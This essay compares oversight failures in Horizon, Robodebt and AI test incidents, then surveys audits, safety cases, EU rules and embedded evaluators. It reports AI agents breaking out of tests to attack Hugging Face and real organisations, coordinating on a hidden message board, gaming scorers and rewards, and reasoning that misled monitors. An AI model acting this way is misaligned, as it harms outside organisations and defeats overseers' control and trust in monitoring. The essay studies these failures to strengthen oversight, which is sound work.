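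Better software would have prevented the harm only if Fujitsu had removed nearly every fault that could create a shortfall, which nobody can promise for a large accounting system. The Post Office could instead have refused to prosecute without other evidence of theft, such as missing cash turning up in someone's bank account. But a rule limited to prosecutions would not have been enough for most victims. By 30 September 2026, more than 14,000 people had received about £1.7 billion in compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. That is roughly 14 people for every wrongful conviction, so the rule would also have had to cover demands for money.

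The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, would probably resist such a simple explanation. In the Post Office's response to the inquiry, he said that many people had made harmful choices over two decades and that the organisation had not listened to postmasters. The inquiry has also been slow to say who was responsible. Its *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) explains that the first volume covers the human impact and compensation. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date for the rest, and described even that as deeply unlikely.

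### Robodebt: software that followed a bad rule

Robodebt was an Australian scheme, begun in 2015, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. While claiming, she truthfully reports no income. The tax office has only her total for the year, $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, she gets a bill for $6,500, although she owes nothing.

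The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that income averaging, as the government used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. Catherine Holmes, who led the commission, called it a "patently unreliable methodology" when used without other evidence. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each.

A tester who compared the software with its specification would have found nothing wrong, because the software divided correctly. The department could instead have taken a thousand people whose payslips it already had, averaged their incomes, and counted how many false debts appeared. This cheap technical test would have exposed the problem, though a lawyer would still have had to say whether the rule was legal. A human reviewer told to apply the same rule would have produced the same debts more slowly.

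The government had plenty of warnings. The commission heard that officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that oversight agencies held several inquiries and that a tribunal rejected averaging in numerous decisions. The scheme continued because, when a tribunal cancelled one person's debt, the rule still applied to everyone else.

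Requiring evidence of what people earned in each fortnight would have prevented most of the false debts. Ministers could also have shortened the harm by suspending the scheme when criticism became heavy. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, dates the heavy criticism to the end of 2016. In November 2019, the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone. It could have ended the practice almost three years earlier with the information it already had.

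### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI wanted to measure how well the agents could find and exploit security weaknesses, and had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's account of what the agents did, how it had set up the tests, and how its staff detected and responded to the problem.

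The models behaved badly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack it, and some noted in their reasoning that doing so was outside their task. One agent hesitated, then went ahead after another posted its approval. Others refused to take part, so the task did not make the attack inevitable. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend) as of security.

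The set-up encouraged this conduct. The test included 198 tasks, out of 898 (22%), that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR found that some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had also left off the protections it gives customers. It later found that using the instructions and surrounding software of its public product could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

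OpenAI had a good reason to leave some of these protections off, because software that blocks hacking would hide how well a model can hack. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and alerts a person need not interfere with the test. OpenAI already had such monitors for much of its other work but was not running them on these tests.

OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of the problem early. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board to move through the network. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July.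 The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand how much it mattered. The agents had built a new board by 8 July.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, too late to shorten it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI then moved quickly and publicly disclosed its part on 21 July.

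OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the incident is an easy case for it. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and on 27 June they investigated an alert and let the test continue.

The decision to resume testing on 7 July is a more convincing candidate for the single change. OpenAI had already stopped testing, so waiting longer would have required no new tool. If it had waited until someone could explain what the agents had been doing, its leaders might have learned what the May team and the June responders already knew, though they might still have misjudged the danger.

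An earlier response could also have changed the models. The model that led the attack was being trained while the original message board was running, and serious unauthorised communication between agents increased during one of the training runs that produced it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents sometimes received rewards after using methods that OpenAI had not intended. A slow response in May may therefore have contributed to the models' bad conduct in July, so it is hard to divide the blame between the models and the company.

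### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during security exercises. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises had left the connection open.

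Checking the connection before each run would probably have prevented these incidents, and Anthropic agrees that they would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The check is technical and takes little effort. It seems to have been missing for an organisational reason, because two companies were involved and neither made sure the other had done it.

Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access, so the same check would not have helped. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still make sense if the connection turns out to be open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and may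 lead the model to conclude that the real websites it finds are part of the exercise.

Anthropic's view of the models' conduct changed as it investigated. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mainly because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest model stopped once it recognised that its target was real. In a later assessment, Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written.

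It had changed its mind partly because of experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The newest model's decision to stop looked partly like luck, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns. A sealed connection would have hidden these faults but not fixed them. In a simulation based on its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

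Detection was the weakest part. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test records, some time after the event. It later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its July search had missed, so the earliest break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. Before that discovery, when the earliest known case dated from April, the office of Rep. Greg Casar, an American congressman, wrote that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic acted quickly once it started looking on 23 July, suspending its security tests that day and publishing its findings a week later.

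Monitoring the models' reasoning might not have prevented Anthropic's incidents. When the company tested new monitors of this kind on the incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitors to treat everything as simulated. Monitors that could block actions as they happened caught the behaviour reliably. A reader relying only on OpenAI's report might have chosen the wrong kind of monitor.

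### Who had to prove what

| Case | Who could see a problem | How long it lasted | Change most likely to have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Sub-postmasters, and staff with records of faults | Wrongful convictions over 16 years | Other evidence before demanding money or prosecuting |
| Robodebt | Claimants, lawyers, a tribunal | Almost three years after heavy criticism | Evidence of fortnightly income before claiming a debt |
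| Hugging Face | An internal team, then on-call staff | Over six weeks from the May sighting to the attack | No restart until someone had explained the agents' behaviour |
| Anthropic's tests | Nobody, until the search in July | About seven months before anyone found the earliest case | Checking the connection before each run |

In every case except Anthropic's, someone already had good evidence of the problem. The evidence had little effect because the system kept running unless someone could show that it was wrong. Sub-postmasters had to disprove Horizon's figures, and welfare claimants had to find old payslips. OpenAI's on-call staff faced a milder version of this, since a test continued unless they saw enough reason to stop it.

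OpenAI has since reversed this for its most severe alerts. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The person on call, who may be tired and reluctant to halt a colleague's expensive experiment, needs no extra insight to follow this rule. It will also stop much harmless work. If one alert in 50 is real and each pause lasts half a day, the company loses about 25 days of testing for each real problem it catches. That delay seems reasonable for avoiding a break-in, but it might not be if the alerts concerned minor errors.

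Anthropic's case supports the technical answer more strongly. Encouraging staff to speak up would have achieved little, because nobody knew anything was wrong. The company needed an automatic check or a person whose job was to look for problems.

The older cases are also a poor guide to how quickly an organisation must respond. A committee that met once a month could have spared most of the convicted sub-postmasters, but it would have been too slow for the attack on Hugging Face, which took three days. An organisation that uses fast agents has to decide in advance what should stop them and, in the worst cases, let software stop them. OpenAI says it is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

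### How far to believe the reports

People write reports about failures, so case studies reveal little about how often the same arrangements work. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident runs to 37 pages, according to Fortune (2026), but nobody writes a report that long when an engineer stops a test as a precaution and nothing goes wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents defied their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results. Calculating a failure rate from that count would also require the number of runs the agents completed without trouble.

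Anthropic's July report found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The company later widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. But it used Claude to review the 9.2 million records that a first scan had flagged, and Claude might have judged acceptable the same behaviour that one of the company's monitors had already failed to catch.

The companies also wrote much of the evidence themselves. METR's investigation is the best outside account of the Hugging Face attack, but three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine, excluded its own response from the investigation, and could remove confidential information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR says it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that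 this affected some of its wording and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

Even so, OpenAI and METR differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says a primary cause was that they were trying to cheat by looking up solutions online, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Hiding the answers better would address the first motive but do little about the second. With either motive, the agents would have had less reason to attack if they could have reported a task as impossible without being penalised.

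Hindsight makes organisational faults look more obvious than they were. The alert of 27 June stands out because readers know what happened two weeks later. Judging the on-call staff fairly requires knowing how many similar alerts they had seen and how many had been harmless. Letting the test continue was careless if this was one of two alerts, but most sensible people might have done the same if it was one of 500. The Robodebt decisions are harder to excuse this way, because people told the government plainly, and for years, what was wrong.

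### Warnings that led someone to stop

In some cases a test result or an odd pattern was enough to prompt a correction. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training was addressing notes to an imaginary "reviewer" and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the exercises and restarted from an earlier version.

In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training exercises for about a month because staff were producing them faster than anyone could check them. It found problems with more than 10% of the exercises in use and reinstated those only once they were fixed. Automated monitors flagged faulty exercises, but reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms. Anthropic is now making flags harder to dismiss.

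To test whether removing faulty exercises was worthwhile, Anthropic trained a model on 80 exercises that it knew models could cheat. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while the company's released models misbehaved less. This is decent evidence that removing such exercises prevents harm, though it comes from the company that removed them. Removing them also didn't prevent the incidents that Anthropic found in July.

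The pauses that summer are weaker examples of foresight because they followed real break-ins. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and Anthropic paused some for several weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold, at what it called significant cost.

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Testing found the fault before release, and people with the authority to stop the launch did so. But by then Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over Hugging Face, so the company had more reason to be careful than in May.

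A company can also decide in advance when it will stop. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026, the same month it threw away three days of training. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The usual argument for such a change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead.

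Anthropic still paused some of its training that summer, so it did not need the pledge to stop. But nobody outside the company could have counted on that pause. If a company promises to stop but carries on, people can say it broke its word, and staff who want to stop can point to the promise. Without a promise, those staff have to win the argument again each time, probably when a rival is about to release something.

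## How can outsiders tell whether an organisation's judgement deserves trust?

A company that has dropped its promise to pause may still have leaders who would pause when they should, but outsiders can't tell whether it does. The company's website is little help, because careful and careless AI companies publish much the same statements about taking safety seriously, employing experts and leaving hard decisions to senior staff.

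Such a statement is weak evidence under Goldman's test for a second opinion. If 95% of careful companies and 90% of careless ones publish one, a reader who started with even odds should end up about 51% confident that the company is careful. Outsiders need evidence that would be hard for a careless company to produce.

A clean record is weak evidence of good judgement when disasters are rare. A careless company that ran a 5% risk of disaster each year would still have a 77% chance of getting through five years without one. Its staff might remember a dozen near misses from that time that outsiders never heard about.

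### Why distrusted experts turn to numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials usually rely on calculation because of outside pressure, rather than because it worked so well in physics. Experts give up discretion and adopt strict rules of calculation when powerful people distrust their judgement, and they have less reason to do so when their position is secure.

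One of his cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. From 1936, Congress required the benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs. The engineers could largely decide for themselves what counted as a benefit until railways, electricity companies and rival government agencies attacked their figures. They then needed rules that an opponent could check, and their cost-benefit analysis became more detailed and uniform. French state engineers, who came from elite schools and had fewer powerful critics, made similar calculations but kept more freedom to use their own judgement.

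Porter also describes British actuaries in the 1850s who told a parliamentary committee that no formula could show whether a life insurance company was sound, and that only an experienced actuary could judge. They had a point, since two companies with identical accounts might have insured very different people. But a fraudulent insurer could have used the same argument to resist outside checks.

The demand for technical measures of AI fits Porter's pattern. AI developers have power over strangers, know far more about their systems than anyone else, and have given people reasons to doubt them. If Porter is right, people would ask them for error rates and benchmarks even if these were rather poor measures, because outsiders can check a number more easily than a developer's character. A hospital manager may likewise prefer a tool with a published score because she can defend that choice if something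 goes wrong. This is a reason to ask whether people want a score because it is informative or because it is easy to defend, though it doesn't show whether the score is accurate.

### Claims that a stranger can check

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes ways for developers to make claims that other people can verify. It uses a deliberately narrow definition, under which a developer is trustworthy if it routinely provides enough evidence for its claims. Brundage and colleagues accept that this is only part of trustworthy development. Their proposals therefore deal with evidence of trustworthiness and leave open what makes a developer trustworthy.

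They group the mechanisms as institutional, software and hardware. One example of each gives the idea:

- **A bounty (institutional).** The company pays strangers who find biased or unsafe behaviour in its system, which gives people it doesn't employ a reason to look for problems.
- **An audit trail (software).** Developers keep a log of the data, tests and versions behind a system, so that an investigator can later reconstruct how it came to fail.
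- **A secure enclave (hardware).** Part of a chip runs a program in isolation and produces a signed record of which program it ran. A hospital could use the record to check that its vendor is running the version that testers approved and not a cheaper one.

Companies and governments have since built versions of all of these. In 2021 Twitter offered prizes for finding bias in its photo-cropping algorithm, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, and Nvidia has added secure enclaves to its AI chips. But the developer still chooses which claims to make, so a vendor could prove that it runs the approved version without mentioning how often that version misses small clots.

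*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify leading developers' safety and security claims and judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. When the paper appeared in January 2026, most outside assessments relied on public information and products. Where assessors did see more, developers could strongly influence when they worked, what they examined and what they published.

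METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol that June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers could allow for it, but they could not tell how much to allow.

Assessors who see only the finished model may also miss important risks. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research points out that a model can do damage inside the company long before its release. It adds that the danger often lies as much in how the company handles a model, for example whether its monitors cover every use, as in the model itself. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator. The Hugging Face attack still supports the conclusion, because the agents were running in an internal test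 and staff had let the test continue after an alert.

### How a safety case joins tests to judgement

Outsiders can more easily tell where a company's judgement went wrong if they can see both the test results and the reasoning that connects them to a decision. A safety case is meant to set out both the evidence and the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the use of safety cases to safety-critical industries. Britain, for example, began to require them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

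A test report on the hospital's clot-finding tool might give the rate of missed clots. The safety case would have to show why that rate was acceptable at this hospital. The reasons might be that the test patients resembled the hospital's own, that a radiologist would still read every scan within a few hours, and that someone would recheck a sample of unflagged scans each month. A doctor who knew that scans often waited until the next morning could reject the claim about radiologists without disputing the test results.

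In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for the work of outside safety assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle gives the company time to fix what the assessors find before the assessors publish it. This delay makes good sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but less for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because nobody can exploit that finding and the public may want to know about it quickly.

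In November OpenAI described its first outside assessments as complementing its own safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's account of four claims that Apollo will examine. They concern subversion, in which a model secretly works against its developer's attempts to control it or its successors. Evidence for each claim leaves a question that no test can settle alone:

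| Claim | Possible evidence | What someone must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data and records of changes to training | Whether a few bad exercises could have taught it |
| Strong tests do not bring it out | Evaluations and red-teaming | Whether the tests were realistic enough to fool the model |
| Models have not attempted it inside the company | Logs and flagged behaviour | Whether the monitors covered every use |
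| The reasoning behind it would be detectable | Monitors' results on planted examples | Whether planted examples resemble the real thing |

A company's claim that no model has attempted subversion depends heavily on its claim that it could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Suppose models had made ten attempts. If monitors had a 50% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, the chance of catching none would be about 0.1%. If they had a 5% chance, it would be about 60%. An empty log is therefore excellent evidence in the first case and almost none in the second, and readers can't tell which case applies if the company reports only the empty log.

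### When checking turns into paperwork

People can also write a safety case mainly to have one. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had been flying for about thirty years. They treated the task as paperwork and left unresolved more than 40% of the hazards they had listed.

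The accountancy scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors rarely inspect the work people care about. They inspect the organisation's own system for controlling that work, because it produces records they can check. In a hospital, they might confirm that the AI committee met every month and minuted its decisions without learning whether those decisions were good.

Power thought that organisations respond to audits in one of two ways. Some set up an office to satisfy the auditors and let everyone else carry on as before, so the audit has little effect. In others, the audit changes the work itself. For example, radiologists who had to record a reason for every override might override less often to avoid the form.

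The philosopher Onora O'Neill complained in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that managers and governments choose performance indicators because they are easy to measure, and that professionals then serve the indicators at the expense of patients and pupils. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove and colleagues, 2003) found evidence of this in New York and Pennsylvania after the states published death rates for heart surgery. Doctors and hospitals appear to have avoided sicker patients, whose deaths would have damaged their figures, and sicker patients did worse as a result.

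The alternative is to leave professionals alone, and a children's heart unit in Bristol shows the harm this can do. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist there, became worried in the late 1980s that too many babies were dying after surgery and began to collect figures. Senior colleagues resisted him for years. A public inquiry later estimated that between 1991 and 1995 the unit had 30 to 35 more deaths among children under one than a typical English unit would have had. The surgeons were experienced professionals, and they judged that they were doing well enough. Bolsin was junior to several of the people he was criticising, and his figures were the only thing he had that they could not dismiss simply because of his rank.

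So unaudited judgement tends to protect insiders, which seems to me to matter more than the time audits often waste. O'Neill doesn't defend the Bristol arrangement either. She wants what she calls intelligent accountability, in which professionals explain their work to independent people with the time and experience to assess it. That costs more than counting forms. For AI, it would mean paying assessors who could read a training log and argue with the engineer who wrote it.

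A regulator could test whether auditors assess an organisation's judgement or only check that it followed procedure. It might give several audit firms the records of a system with a known fault, preferably a fault that someone had noticed and a manager had explained away, and see which firms reported it. A firm that checked only whether meetings took place would approve the system.

### What European law requires of systems and of people

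The EU's AI Act has separate rules for how well a system works, how people oversee it and what staff know about it. The rules in the first two rows of the table apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in lending, hiring and medicine.

| Article | What it requires | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with accuracy figures in the instructions for use | Test the system |
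| 14 | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias | Plant errors and count how many the overseers catch |
| 4 | Sufficient AI literacy among the staff of developers and deployers, as far as those organisations can ensure it | Question the staff |

Article 15 comes closest to a technical standard, but someone still has to decide what level of accuracy is appropriate. Article 14 concerns human oversight, but its duties fall mainly on the developer, who must design the system so that people can oversee it. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

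Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which is unusual for a law. But it only requires that overseers can remain aware of the bias. A developer could put a warning about it on the screen, and radiologists could read it each morning and still accept as many wrong suggestions as before. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police list, it generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check may add less protection than expected if both people see the machine's answer first.

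In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies of this kind and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require of them. The policies can then do harm, because a government can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, and blame that official when it fails. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and that the public review both before the system goes into use. Agencies would then carry the burden of proof that fell on sub-postmasters and welfare claimants.

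Johann Laux asks how to design oversight given that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He borrows the idea of institutionalised distrust from democratic politics, where voters can rely on officials partly because elections and courts are designed on the assumption that officials may misbehave. His six principles include regular renewal of overseers' mandates, collective decisions, and ways to challenge decisions in court. A hospital that followed them might give its AI committee fixed terms, include members from outside the hospital, and let patients appeal. Green's proposal would stop some bad systems from starting, while Laux's is more useful once a system is running and its overseers have grown too comfortable with it.

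Nobody can yet say how well Articles 14 and 15 work, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. They now apply from December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 4 has applied since February 2025. In its original Omnibus proposal, the Commission wanted governments to encourage AI literacy instead of requiring companies to ensure it. The adopted text, which companies must follow, may differ from the proposal, but the Commission's willingness to drop the duty suggests that it did not expect much from a requirement for "sufficient" literacy.

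### Certificates for management and tests for products

Companies can also ask for a certificate showing that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in 2023. The standard requires policies, clear responsibilities, a process for assessing risks, internal audits and regular reviews by managers. These are parts of organisational capacity, and testing the software would not detect any of them. But two certified hospitals could use tools with very different error rates.

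A product test has the opposite weakness. It can show that the clot-finding tool met a required error rate in March, but not that anyone will notice if an April update makes it worse. A buyer who can afford only one kind of check should probably choose based on whether the product or the organisation is more likely to fail. The product test is worth more for a simple tool that never changes. But if a developer updates a chatbot every few weeks, last month's test is less useful than knowing that somebody competent will run the next one.

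Companies often mention standards in ways that are hard to check. OpenAI wrote in its frontier governance framework that ISO 42001 and other standards had informed its approach to risk. This may well be true, but it is a much weaker claim than being certified to a standard, because no auditor could show it to be false.

Some auditors now combine organisational and technical checks. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the AICPA, an accountants' body, and AIUC. It pairs SOC 2, an established examination of an organisation's controls, with a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she is not a neutral judge of how many companies need one. But her warning that technical evaluators and auditors of management are each competent to do only part of the job is convincing, because it limits what her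 own firm can claim.

### Who audits, and who sees the result

Several American laws and promises from 2026 cover audits of AI developers. They differ most in who may do the audits and how much the public learns from them.

| Arrangement | Who audits | What they examine | What outsiders can go on | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent party that the developer hires each year | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | The published framework, and action by the attorney general | Audits start in January 2028 |
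| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Independent organisations, if a company chooses to use them | AI systems and models, including whether they comply with state law | State requirements for assessors and a registry of auditors | SB 813 starts in January 2027 |
| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator that the company works with | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work | Reports go to a committee of the company's board | Signed in September, voluntary |
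| Anthropic's pledge | METR, with others at lower levels of access | Risks, incidents and safety practices | METR publishes, with narrow redactions | Under way since October |
| OpenAI's pledge | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | A separate set of questions for each | Assessors publish after OpenAI removes confidential information | Pilots announced in November |

Illinois has the only law in the table that makes audits compulsory. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) notes that California and New York also regulate large developers but do not require a yearly audit. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Illinois requirement applies to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company covered, $3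 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue, so a bad audit would probably harm the company more through publicity than through the fine.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois auditors check whether a company has complied with its own standards. This is better than nothing because an audit can reveal broken promises, but it also rewards companies for promising less.

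Anthropic's safety policy shows how an auditor could miss a change in an organisation's commitments. In 2023 the company promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under the third level, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the current policy lacked some of the detail the company had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that the newer policy did contain thresholds for the fourth level. An auditor who compared the company's conduct only with the newer policy would have found nothing wrong. To notice the change, she would have had to compare the two policies. The public needs auditors to do this at least as much as it needs them to check compliance.

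The Illinois law also protects employees who report safety concerns, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes. These protections begin in January 2027, a year before the audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They may prove more useful than the audits, because an engineer who has watched a colleague dismiss an alert already knows where the problem is, while an auditor visits once a year and has to know what to ask for.

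California made its scheme voluntary. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says that SB 813 will set up independent verification organisations, under the direction of a state agency, and require them to have appropriate expertise. AB 1405 adds a registry with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a new commission to write minimum and advanced standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Voluntary audits tend to attract companies that expect to pass. But if most of a company's rivals had been audited, its customers could reasonably ask why it had not.

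The White House accord, which six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method, and Desai adds that it doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both comply even if one invited a team of sceptics for a year and the other paid a friendly consultant for a week. Three weeks before signing, OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules in Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, so at least one signatory did not regard voluntary commitments as enough.

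### Evaluators inside the building

The most ambitious promises are to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the same access as its staff. Anthropic's chief executive made this commitment in September 2026, and OpenAI's matched it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Their access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three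 levels of access still need its approval to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison makes the arrangement sound a little more independent than it is, because a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't dismiss them.

OpenAI's terms for outside assessors are more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see some unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes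 a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will publish what it learns, but its work is primarily for OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to a consultant than an auditor.

Critics said that this fell well short of "employee-like access", the phrase OpenAI's chief executive had used in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees at all. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the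 assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the access over time. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* follows AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations in general, but nobody has much experience of putting outsiders inside an AI company. The limits on conversation still seem the worst part of the arrangement. Model checkpoints and source code are good evidence of what a system does, but to find out whether managers dismissed a warning, an assessor needs to hear from the person who gave it, and that person may not want her employer to arrange the meeting.

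Both companies also chose their own evaluators. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that suggests how much this can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories began to pollute less.

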